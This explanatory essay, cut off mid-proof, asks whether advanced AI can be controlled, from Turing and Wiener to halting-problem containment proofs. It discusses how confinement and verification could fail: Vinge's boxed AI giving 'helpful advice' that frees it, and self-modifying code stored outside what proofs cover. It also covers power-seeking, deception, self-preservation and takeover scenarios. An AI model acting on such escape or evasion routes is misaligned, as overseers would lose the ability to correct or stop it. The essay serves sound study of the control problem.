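# Can advanced AI be controlled at all? The claim that AI capability has no fundamental limits, and what follows from it

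## The claim of 2014 and what it would mean to control an AI

The AI control problem is the question of how people could keep control of machines much more capable than themselves. Researchers disagree about whether it has a solution, partly because they disagree about how capable machines can become. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) linked the two questions in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a short article published on 1 May in The Independent, a British newspaper. The four authors were Stephen Hawking, a physicist at Cambridge; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had co-written the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*; and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek.

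The four scientists were prompted to write by a Hollywood film about a superhuman machine. They thought AI might end war, disease and poverty, or might be the last big event in human history, and they complained mainly that there was little serious research on the risks outside four non-profit institutes. They were not neutral on that point, since Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were advisers to one of the four, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk*. Their argument about control takes up only a few sentences. They saw "no fundamental limits" to what AI could achieve in the distant future. In the short term, they wrote, its impact depends on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

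Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. No law of physics stops people from arranging matter so that it computes better than a human brain. Hawking and colleagues argue for this, in one sentence: a brain is itself an arrangement of particles, and no physical law rules out arrangements that perform more advanced computations.
2. Machines could therefore come to exceed people by a wide margin, perhaps through an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability grows rapidly because each generation of AI helps to build a better one. They argue for this too, though thinly. They take the mechanism from the mathematician Irving Good, who described it in 1965, and call an explosive transition "possible".
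3. Machines that far ahead would have the power to defeat whatever restraints people put on them. This they only suggest. "One can imagine", they write, technology that outsmarts financial markets, manipulates leaders and develops weapons nobody understands.
4. So control may be impossible. They leave this as a question.

The claim of "no fundamental limits" is broader than the reason behind it supports. If no physical law makes the brain the best possible computer, human intelligence is not the upper limit, but there may still be a limit above it. Three of the four authors were physicists and knew that nature has limits, so the fair reading is that there is no fundamental limit at or just above the human level, which is all the rest of the argument needs.

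*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) objects to a more formal version of even that narrower claim. This version rests on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, the conjecture that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. If the principle holds, a computer could do whatever a brain does, since a brain is such a system. The paper argues that nobody has proved the principle, and that nobody could apply it to a brain anyway, because the simulation would have to start from the quantum state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and of the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy. That is a good reason not to expect anyone to copy a brain particle by particle, but it matters less for the claim of 2014, which requires only that some arrangement of matter compute better than a brain. Chess programs beat every human player without a model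 of anyone's brain. The claim does assume that intelligent behaviour is a kind of computation. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of proofs about what AI cannot do, states this assumption openly among its basic definitions.

The larger gap is between capability and loss of control. A machine able to defeat its restraints is dangerous only if something leads it to do so, and Hawking and colleagues don't say what would. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung that addresses this. Dung holds that AI able to disempower humanity is feasible by 2100, and that rival developers will build it because none of them can solve the problem by holding back alone. He argues that some of this AI will be misaligned, meaning that its goals will differ from what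 people want, because alignment is an extremely hard technical problem. He also argues that misaligned AI will try to take power, because power helps with almost any goal. The 2014 article covers feasibility and hints at the rivalry when it mentions an "IT arms race", but it doesn't include the premises about misalignment and power-seeking.

Some evidence supports those premises, but it is weak. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of AI systems from before mid-2025, looking at eight properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The label means that the evidence leans towards the risk but comes mostly from artificial test settings. It is not a probability, and the systems studied are no longer the most capable.

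### Kinds of limit

A fundamental limit is a bound that logic, mathematics or physics sets and that no design or budget can remove. A practical limit comes from present money, energy, data, chips, methods or time, and may move. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people, and than large groups of experts, at almost every intellectual task), sorts the fundamental ones by origin. With practical limits added, the list looks like this:

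| Kind of limit | What sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | Logic | No single program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. |
| Computational complexity | The number of steps a problem takes | On ever larger boards, the work of finding the winner at chess under perfect play grows exponentially. |
| Physics | Laws of nature | No signal travels faster than light. |
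| Missing information | What anyone can observe, and how precisely | Small errors in measuring today's air ruin a forecast for one particular day next year. |
| Practical limits | Present resources and methods | A shortage of chips delays a training run until factories make more. |

The boundaries between kinds of limits are not always clear. Better instruments can reduce a shortage of information for a while, although no instrument measures with infinite precision. People also easily mistake a practical limit for a fundamental one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sending a person to the Moon, which was out of reach for nearly all of history but a realistic plan by the middle of the twentieth century.

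A limit on AI protects people only if it prevents a machine from gaining the abilities it would need to escape their control, which the speed of light does not do. Limits also apply to the programs people use to oversee AI. If no program can answer a certain question about all other programs, then no program that people write to check an AI can answer it either. So "AI has fundamental limits" and "people can control AI" are separate claims, and proving that a limit exists may make control look harder.

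### Directing a machine, or getting what one wants

Hawking and colleagues did not define control, and later writers have not agreed on a definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the definitions of "loss of control" in use and finds that even the two with the broadest backing differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. If a company cannot stop its model on Tuesday but can on Wednesday, it has lost control under the European definition, but probably not under the report's. The *Playbook* instead proposes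 grading events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. Its scale runs from a "deviation" that people contain fairly easily to a "strict" loss that is permanent, such as human extinction.

Definitions like these are about directing a machine, which can mean several things. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy illustrates them with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under "explicit" control, the car brakes immediately, in the middle of the highway. Under "implicit" control, it uses some common sense and pulls onto the shoulder. Under "aligned" control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the first rest stop. Under "delegated" control, the passenger gives no order, and the car stops at a gym because its software rates a workout as good for him. Somewhere between explicit and delegated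 control, the passenger stops being in charge, but explicit control is no better, because obeying him literally leaves him stopped in traffic.

Chin and colleagues instead define control by its outcome, as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. The sun will rise tomorrow whatever anyone does, so nobody controls the sunrise. A farmer who brings in a great harvest but can't cook still goes hungry, so power over the crops isn't enough to control whether the farmer eats. Control also requires a working loop of observing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and lower-level goals that serve the higher ones.

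The answer to the 2014 question depends on what control means. If it means command, then people cannot control a superintelligence that nobody can command. If it means getting the outcomes they have chosen, Chin and colleagues suggest that people might keep control of food, courts and friendships without directing the machine. They also describe the reverse case, in which people lose control although no AI gains any, as when a court is overwhelmed by fake evidence made with AI.

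Their definition is broad enough to include the airline chatbot that promised a customer a discount against company policy, a case that tells us little about superintelligence. The hope of good outcomes without command also looks fragile if the machine is stronger than everyone and has goals that conflict with theirs. A definition that fits the question of 2014 has to cover both the outcome and the machine. Control is people's ability to get the outcomes they choose from an AI system, including the ability to correct it or stop it. The definition includes correction because people change their minds, and a machine that perfectly carried out the wishes of 2014 but accepted no new ones would be out of control by now.

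A controllable AI can still be unsafe. *Impossibility Results in AI* argues that people often make unsafe choices, and that a controllable system will carry them out.

### A guarantee, or good odds

Someone who asks whether AI can be controlled "at all" may want a guarantee or only a high probability. Yampolskiy's pessimism is mostly about guarantees. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opposing opinions about AI risk, reconstructs his argument that keeping a superintelligence under control forever would take a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as perpetual motion. People would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance after a catastrophe. Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a system has some stated property, comes close to certainty but doesn't reach it. A system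 that modifies itself can also store parts of its code elsewhere, where no proof about the system would cover them.

Even if all of that is right, it rules out only a guarantee of control. The odds of keeping control depend on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of losing control were 1% every year, people would more likely than not have lost it after 69 years, and in the long run they would almost certainly lose it. If the chance were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total risk over all future time would stay below 2%. Control isn't guaranteed in either case, but the analogy with perpetual motion fits the constant risk much better than the shrinking one. Which of them is realistic depends on whether safety methods improve faster than the AI systems do.

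Some impossibilities are also harmless. Uuk and colleagues repeat Yampolskiy's demonstration that explicit control can never be complete, because no machine can fully obey the order "Disobey me".

Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide how likely success must be to count as "reliably" achieving it. They mention engineers who are content if equipment stays within its operating conditions 95% of the time, but few people would accept that figure if a single failure meant a permanent loss.

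### Whose control

Hawking and colleagues treat "who controls it" as a short-term question and "whether it can be controlled" as a long-term one, but the two questions overlap. Uuk and colleagues assess control from the developer's side, and note that a developer's success can leave a user with less control. For example, a model may refuse a user's instruction because its developer trained it to. Similarly, a dictator with a perfectly obedient superintelligence would have solved the control problem only for himself. For any claim about control, Chin and colleagues therefore ask who has it and at what level, treating individuals, organised groups and humanity as a whole separately.

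Every operator can control its own system while no one controls the overall result. The *International AI Safety Report* calls one version of this "passive" loss of control. Competition and trust in AI lead people to hand over important decisions until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee, even if no AI resists control. An off-switch is not much help in such a case, for reasons that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists: somebody has to notice the harmful activity, trace its source, have the authority to intervene, and be able to interrupt the system while essential services continue. Back-up copies help keep those services running but make the system harder to interrupt. Even with a working off-switch for every AI in the country, a society could depend on these systems too much to turn any of them off.

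### Three ways to exercise control

People can restrict what a system is able to do, shape its goals, or decide not to build it.

Restriction, or containment, aims to prevent harm whatever the system's goals are. Stix and colleagues would restrict where a system works, what tools and connections it has there, and what it may do with them. A model with no internet access and no authority to spend money can do less damage than one with both. The 2014 article only suggests that a highly capable system would defeat its restraints, and this is the weak point in its argument. Uuk and colleagues accept that safety measures might contain a misaligned system, but add that the measures needed depend on how capable the system is, and that researchers dispute whether any would be enough for the most capable systems.

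Alignment is the attempt to make a system's goals and behaviour match what people want. It deals with the premises that the 2014 argument lacks. Uuk and colleagues consider it enough to give the developer control, reasoning that a system which robustly pursues its developer's aims will remain controllable. Stix and colleagues are less sure, since a system with the right goals could still malfunction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for which Russell and Tegmark sat on the steering committee, uses "control" more narrowly to mean monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary, and lists "alignment" separately in its glossary. In the wider sense of control, people use both methods to get the outcomes they choose.

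The 2014 article gives little sense that people could choose not to build advanced AI. Hawking and colleagues compared the world's attitude to AI with being told that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and replying that we'll leave the lights on. The comparison illustrates complacency well, but it leaves out that AI, unlike the aliens, will arrive only if people make it. The four scientists mentioned a proposed treaty against autonomous weapons, and for the longer term they asked for research. Refusal is already routine for single products. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, risk assessments now determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars. Refusing a whole technology is harder because of the rivalry in Dung's argument. Each developer may prefer that nobody build a superintelligence and still build one for fear that somebody else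 will.

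## 1951 to 2017: From early warnings to the view that physics leaves ample room

In 1951, Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work in the 1930s laid the foundations of computer science, gave two BBC radio talks about thinking machines. At the end of one, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) predicted that machines would take control. Hawking and colleagues asked 63 years later whether people could stay in control.

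### Obedient machines that surprise their makers

Turing proposed a machine that would learn, unlike most machines of the time, which did one job over and over. It would keep a record of its past choices and their results, and consult the record whenever a similar situation came up. A schoolmaster would teach it with two keys, one for pleasure and the other for pain. Turing thought that once such a method worked, machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872.

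Turing's "therefore" lacks support, because he gave reasons why machines might become cleverer than people but none why clever machines would take over. His design also left the schoolmaster a good deal of power. Besides the two keys, it had a random element, a tape of 0s and 1s that would settle some of the machine's choices, and Turing noted that anyone who faked those choices could steer the machine's development to some extent. In his other talk, on 15 May, he suggested that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though humans would still feel greatly humbled. Historians disagree about how seriously he meant any of this.

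In the May talk, Turing also addressed a common reason for not worrying. Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned computer in the nineteenth century, had observed that a machine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Many people took her to mean that it can do nothing else and so can't surprise its makers. Turing's talk was one of five by British computer pioneers, and *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) shows that three of the speakers disagreed about Lovelace's claim. Douglas Hartree accepted it. Max Newman had doubts, because even a program of moderate length can become too complex for its author to predict. Turing rejected the popular reading. He said that a machine does only what people order it to do, but that people need not know what the consequences of their orders will be. A machine can therefore follow its orders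 exactly and still do something nobody wanted.

Nine years later, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) described a working example, programs that learned to play checkers. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. A simple checkers program rated each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces won and freedom to move. A learning program stopped from time to time, worked out which weights would best have fitted the games it had won rather than lost, and continued playing with those. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener wrote that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

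Wiener worried that although the programmer could still unplug the machine, nobody might know in time that they should. People control things by feedback, which means they see what is happening, decide what to do and then act. Wiener compared a failure of this feedback to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about the position of the legs, so the patient can't stand up. An off-switch is similarly useless to someone who learns of the problem after the damage is done. This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than its operator, as long as it finishes before the operator has understood what it is doing.

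The machine doesn't have to be especially fast either. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles because news from the market is too slow to show him that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a case with higher stakes, in which a machine learns to fight a nuclear war from war games, since nobody could train it on real ones. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere once a machine has started, they had better make certain beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

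Wiener's warning applies to machines that act quickly and whose actions cannot be undone. He asked that human understanding keep pace with the machines' performance, but he did not conclude that control is impossible. His argument leaves open an obvious remedy, making the machine stop and wait for approval, though the owner then loses some of the speed he bought it for. The delay would matter little in a bottle factory but might be too long for an air-defence system.

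Wiener also had an argument that doesn't depend on speed. People want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He pictured a clever Greek slave who ends up running the life of his duller Roman master. The comparison is weaker than the argument from feedback, because a Greek captive had interests of his own before anyone enslaved him, and whether a machine would have any is disputed.

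### Machines that build better machines

Irving Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea that makes the problem urgent. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The machine's superior design ability follows from the definition, but an explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one at least about as easy, and Good had no evidence that it would.

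He went on to call the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often quote the sentence without this proviso, as the collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* at organism.earth does, which makes Good sound like an enthusiast. In the full sentence, he makes the benefits depend on a solution to the control problem and expects the machine itself to provide it. That is close to circular, because people could trust the machine's advice about control only if it were already on their side. To avoid the circularity, they would need advice they could check without trusting the machine, as a mathematician can check a stranger's proof.

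Good doesn't seem to have seen the risk as a reason to hold back. He wrote that "the survival of man" depended on building such a machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, though nobody did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but dropped his hope that the machine would be docile. Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He was answering Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler accepted that superhuman machines were coming and would be a threat, but thought people could surround them with rules or physical barriers and use their results safely.

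Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge argued that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely think of some "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. This is Wiener's problem of mismatched speeds in an extreme form. But Vinge assumed that the prisoner wants to leave, and that the masters will act on advice they haven't understood. The prisoner can't force the masters to hurry, and they could spend a month on each suggestion if they were willing to wait for the benefits.

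Vinge's case against rules concerns whether people would be willing to adopt them. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than one without them, so human competition would favour the dangerous version. He also argued that the military and economic advantages of automation are so great that a country which forbids it merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. Both points show that rivals may be unwilling to accept the disadvantages of control, a problem later central to Dung's argument, but neither shows that control is technically impossible. How serious the problem is depends on how much ability the safety rules take away, which Vinge did not estimate.

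He concluded that people could neither prevent superhuman intelligence nor confine it, but that they still had the "freedom to establish initial conditions". He favoured more work on what he called intelligence amplification, meaning computers and networks that make people more capable. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

### How much computation physics allows

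Turing, Good and Vinge expected machines to surpass human intelligence. Wiener was more cautious, and thought the brain would remain better at some level of reasoning for a long time, even if that level kept rising. Physicists can partly calculate whether machines far beyond the brain are physically possible, because they know something about how much energy a computer needs.

The physicist Rolf Landauer found that only logical operations that lose information must give off heat. This corrected the mathematician John von Neumann's guess in the 1950s that every logical operation must give off a minimum amount, as the MIT engineer Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). The operation NOT turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Anyone who sees the output can work out the input, so in principle the operation needs to give off no heat. ERASE sets a bit to 0 whatever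 it was before, so it loses the earlier value and must give off heat.

The cost arises because the basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one. The old value of the bit has to go somewhere. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, the entropy of the surroundings rises. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant k multiplied by the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, and a bit has two possible states, so the rise is at least k ln 2. At temperature T that means heat of at least kT ln 2. Room temperature is about 300 kelvin, which gives

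(1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup>) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. A device that used the same power and worked exactly at Landauer's limit could erase about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second (20 ÷ (2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup>)).

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how much computing the brain does on its 20 watts. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He judged it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers that may have fractional parts.

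The first figure counts erased bits and the second counts arithmetic operations, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that physics allows a device seven million times better than the brain. On an ordinary chip, a single multiplication involves many operations on bits, only some of which erase information. Carlsmith's figure describes a computer that could do the same tasks as the brain, which works with chemical and electrical signals and doesn't perform floating-point operations.

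Bit erasures can still be compared with floating-point operations by assuming how many bits each operation erases. If each erases 1,000 bits, the 20-watt device could perform 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, which is 7,000 times Carlsmith's estimate. The device would only match that estimate if each operation erased seven million bits. Landauer's limit also applies to erasing bits, not to computing in general. Lloyd reports that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done with reversible operations alone, so a machine that erased very few bits could in principle do much more with the same energy.

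Lloyd asked how fast any computer could possibly run. His example was an "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. His bound follows from quantum mechanics in four steps.

1. A system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/(2E) to change from one state into another that is fully distinguishable from it. The constant ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is 1.0545 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved this result.
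2. Flipping a bit is a change of that kind. With energy E, a computer can therefore make at most 2E/(πħ) flips a second.
3. The total energy in one kilogram of matter is mc<sup>2</sup>, or 8.99 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules.
4. The maximum is therefore 2 × (8.99 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ÷ (3.1416 × 1.0545 × 10<sup>−34</sup>), or about 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second.

Using many processors at once doesn't raise the total speed, because dividing the energy among ten processors makes each run at a tenth of the speed.

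To reach full speed, such a machine would have to turn its entire mass into energy, as much as a 21-megaton bomb releases, during what Science News' *Going to digital extremes* calls its "first and only run". An ordinary laptop has the same energy per kilogram, but nearly all of it is locked up in the mass of its particles and is not used for computing. Lloyd warned that there is no guarantee of ever reaching the limits, but added that small quantum computers in laboratories already flip bits as fast as the energy used for the flipping allows.

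The chips of the time were far below Lloyd's bound in any case. Science News put the best of them at about 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. If computing power kept doubling every two years, as it had for half a century, it would take about 250 years to reach the bound. Lloyd called this trend, known as Moore's law, "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and didn't think it would continue.

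These physical limits are too high to offer any protection. A machine could outmanoeuvre its overseers while running at a tiny fraction of 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second, and the calculation gives no reason to expect a barrier just above the human brain.

### Does the material matter?

Room for computation matters only if computation can produce intelligence. Turing had argued in his May talk that it can. He said a digital computer is universal, meaning it can replace any rival design of calculating machine. He concluded that if the brain is a kind of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain.

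Tegmark made a more physical version of the argument in *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book on the future of AI. He defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, and asked what matter needs in order to remember, compute and learn. To remember, it needs several stable states, such as a ball resting in one of several hollows, or an electric charge. To compute, it needs parts that combine bits by a simple rule, such as NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Enough NAND gates, wired together correctly, can carry out any computation, and engineers have made gates from relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. To learn, matter has to rearrange itself to get better at the desired computation, as a brain does when the connections between its cells grow stronger or weaker.

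Tegmark argued that in each case only the pattern matters, not the material. He compared computation to a wave, which crosses a lake although the water only bobs up and down. Likewise, a program runs the same way on any hardware with the right gates. If intelligence is this sort of pattern, it doesn't have to be carbon-based.

The argument is convincing about what is possible in principle but less informative about what is practical, because a computer's speed, heat and cost still depend on its material. Like the 2014 claim, it also rests on the assumption that the brain's abilities come from computation, which two well-known critics deny. The physicist Roger Penrose believes that the brain relies on quantum effects that an ordinary computer can't reproduce. If he is right, a digital computer might never match a person, although a different kind of machine could perhaps use the same effects.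 The philosopher John Searle argues that running a program is not the same as understanding anything. His objection matters less for control, because a machine that plans better than its overseers is hard to restrain whether or not it understands its plans.

Tegmark did not infer from the physics that people would lose control. His book describes twelve possible futures, all under the same laws of physics. In one, which he calls the "enslaved god", people keep a superintelligence confined and use the technology it invents. In another, the "conquerors" decide that people are a nuisance and get rid of them. In a third, a "protector god" steps in only to prevent disasters, and in a fourth, "reversion", people give up advanced technology altogether. Tegmark thinks the danger comes from machines whose goals differ from ours, whatever the machines are made of.

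### The Asilomar principle

In January 2017 AI researchers met at Asilomar in California and drew up 23 principles for the field. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had helped to found, organised the meeting. One of the principles, called capability caution, is that people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because experts don't agree on the matter.

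The principle is much weaker than the 2014 claim about the world, because it only advises people how to reason when experts disagree. Someone who suspects that AI will level off soon could sign it, as long as they didn't rely on that suspicion for anything important. Read strictly, the principle even counts against the 2014 claim, since "there is no upper limit" is a strong assumption about upper limits.

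*How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017), an article for the institute's own website, soon revived the stronger reading. Conn explained the principle as meaning that it is safer to assume "there are no upper limits" until there is evidence of what AI can achieve. The several researchers she interviewed all broadly agreed that people shouldn't assume a ceiling, but they meant very different things by this.

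Yampolskiy, whose work on guarantees of control came later, treated the principle as a rule for safety engineering. He said that cryptographers plan for the worst case, so AI safety researchers should assume that AI "will become maximally capable" and prepare for that. If they are wrong, he said, "we will still be in great shape". Stefano Ermon of Stanford also favored caution, arguing that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined the present.

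The parallel with cryptography supports Yampolskiy less than it seems to. Designers of codes assume a clever and determined attacker, but usually one with limited computing power. Most modern encryption would fail against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Similarly, no method of control would work against a machine assumed to have no limits of any kind, so assuming such a machine doesn't show which methods would work against the machines people can build. Preparing for the worst also takes money and attention away from other things.

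Dan Weld of the University of Washington made that last complaint. As a scientist, he agreed with the principle because he opposed unjustified assumptions about anything, but he said that it "bothers me" because it seemed to him to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He worried much more about lost jobs, and about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill, than about a system deciding to kill on its own. The principle gives no date, so Weld was objecting to how people would interpret it.

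Two researchers at IBM liked the principle for reasons that had little to do with danger. Guruduth Banavar thought it entirely possible that machines could process information from every source and use it to predict the future and adapt to it, which was his idea of intelligence. He didn't want "artificial limits" to hold back the benefits. Francesca Rossi wanted AI that adds to human intelligence instead of replacing it, and saw no upper limit to what people and machines could do together. Her claim is close to Vinge's intelligence amplification, and it could be true even if machines on their own never became very capable.

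### From possible to buildable

Around the same time, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski identified six premises behind the argument that an intelligence explosion would be dangerous. His talk to a web conference in Zagreb, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), was aimed at the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book of the same name had made the best-known case for that conclusion. The first four premises are that thinking minds exist; that the brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter; that many kinds of mind are possible, with no law that caps intelligence at the human level; and that computers can still become much smaller and faster. The fifth is that an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics and could redesign itself without relearning everything at a human pace. The sixth is that it would want to improve itself, whatever its other goals.

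Physics supports the first four premises quite well, and Cegłowski himself thought most people would find the second easy to accept. It offers little support for the other two. Transistors switch quickly, but a machine that has to test a new drug or a new chip factory must wait for the results. Whether a machine would try to improve itself depends on how people design and train it. Physics also supports some parts of the 2014 argument better than others.

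Cegłowski was careful even about the third premise. He said that someone who saw a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster, yet a motorcycle does. Evolution could never have produced a motorcycle directly, and there may be minds that it could never have produced either. But he expected there to be "*some* natural limit on intelligence". The cleverest possible mind might be twice as clever as a person or sixty thousand times as clever, and nobody knows how to find out which. A large organisation of people with good tools might well keep up with a mind twice as clever as a person, but with one sixty thousand times as clever, people could be in a weaker position than the slow masters in Vinge's story of the prisoner.

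Cegłowski opened his talk with a case where scientists could work out such an answer in advance. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Landauer and Lloyd give similarly reliable figures for energy and computation. There is no equation of that kind for intelligence, and nobody can calculate from a machine's operations per second how well it could persuade, plan or invent.

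Physical possibility also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a design. The motorcycle was physically possible for billions of years before anybody built one. Carlsmith's estimate is about hardware. It assumes that a powerful enough computer could in principle do what a brain does, but somebody would still have to write the software. Vinge took the possibility of failure more seriously than his reputation suggests. He described a future in which designing better computers becomes too complex to automate, so hardware progress levels off and people are left with very powerful machines that never "wake up". The brain proves that human-level intelligence can be built, at least by evolution, but there is no such proof for intelligence well above that level.

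More computation doesn't automatically mean more intelligence, either. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of dog life. He called mere speed "weak" superhumanity and thought that the "strong" kind, a mind that is better and not just faster, would be profoundly different. Chess shows how little extra speed can help. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that examines every line of play must do about 35 times as much work for each extra move it looks ahead. A computer a million times faster could look about four moves further ahead, counting each side's moves separately. Going from the chips of 2000 to Lloyd's bound, a speedup of more than 10<sup>37</sup> times, would add only about 24 moves.

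Better methods can achieve far more than that without faster hardware. The checkers program that Wiener described overtook its maker because it had found better weights, while the computer ran no faster than before. This makes hardware a poor guide to capability. A great deal of computing power may produce nothing remarkable, and a new method may make machines suddenly more capable without any change in the chips that an overseer could count.

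## 2016 to 2022: Proofs that a superintelligence cannot be contained

The physical limits on computers are too high to protect anyone from a capable machine. There are also mathematical limits, including some on what one program can find out about another. Because people would have to rely on programs to check an advanced AI, several researchers have concluded that nobody can contain a superintelligence. The central theorem behind this conclusion is correct and fairly easy to prove, but people dispute how much of the control problem it covers.

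### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that adds two numbers and prints the result soon halts. One that starts at 1 and counts upwards until it reaches a negative number never does. Other cases are much harder. Consider a program that tries every combination of positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and halts if it finds one for which a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup>. It needs only a few lines of code, but to know whether it halts is to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, and that took mathematicians more than 350 years. (The theorem is true, so the program never halts.)

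The halting problem is to find a general method that can take any program and its input and always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether the program would halt. Running the program and waiting is not enough, because a program that has run for a year may still halt tomorrow. Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists, and the American logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent result. The proof assumes that such a method exists, then uses it to construct a program that the method gets wrong.

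1. Call the predictor H. Given any program and any input, H answers "halts" or "runs forever" and is never wrong.
2. Write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program P and asks H whether P would halt if its input were its own text. If H answers "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", Contrary stops at once.
3. Give Contrary its own text as input. H now has to predict what Contrary will do, and Contrary does the opposite.
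4. Either answer from H is wrong, so a perfect predictor can't exist.

This makes the halting problem undecidable, meaning that no single program can answer it correctly for every input. People can still work out whether some particular programs halt, and the adding program clearly does.

### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) based an argument about AI on the halting problem. It began as a preprint, and the revised journal version (Alfonseca and colleagues, 2021) received a lot of press attention.

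The proof generously assumes that people could define harm to humans precisely in a programming language, and could keep a superintelligence perfectly isolated while they decided whether to release it. They would then need a program, Harm, that takes the AI's program and a description of the state of the world, and works out whether running the AI would harm anyone. A second program, Control, would block the harmful runs and allow all the others. The proof shows that nobody can write Harm.

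1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anybody while it is running.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T halts on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
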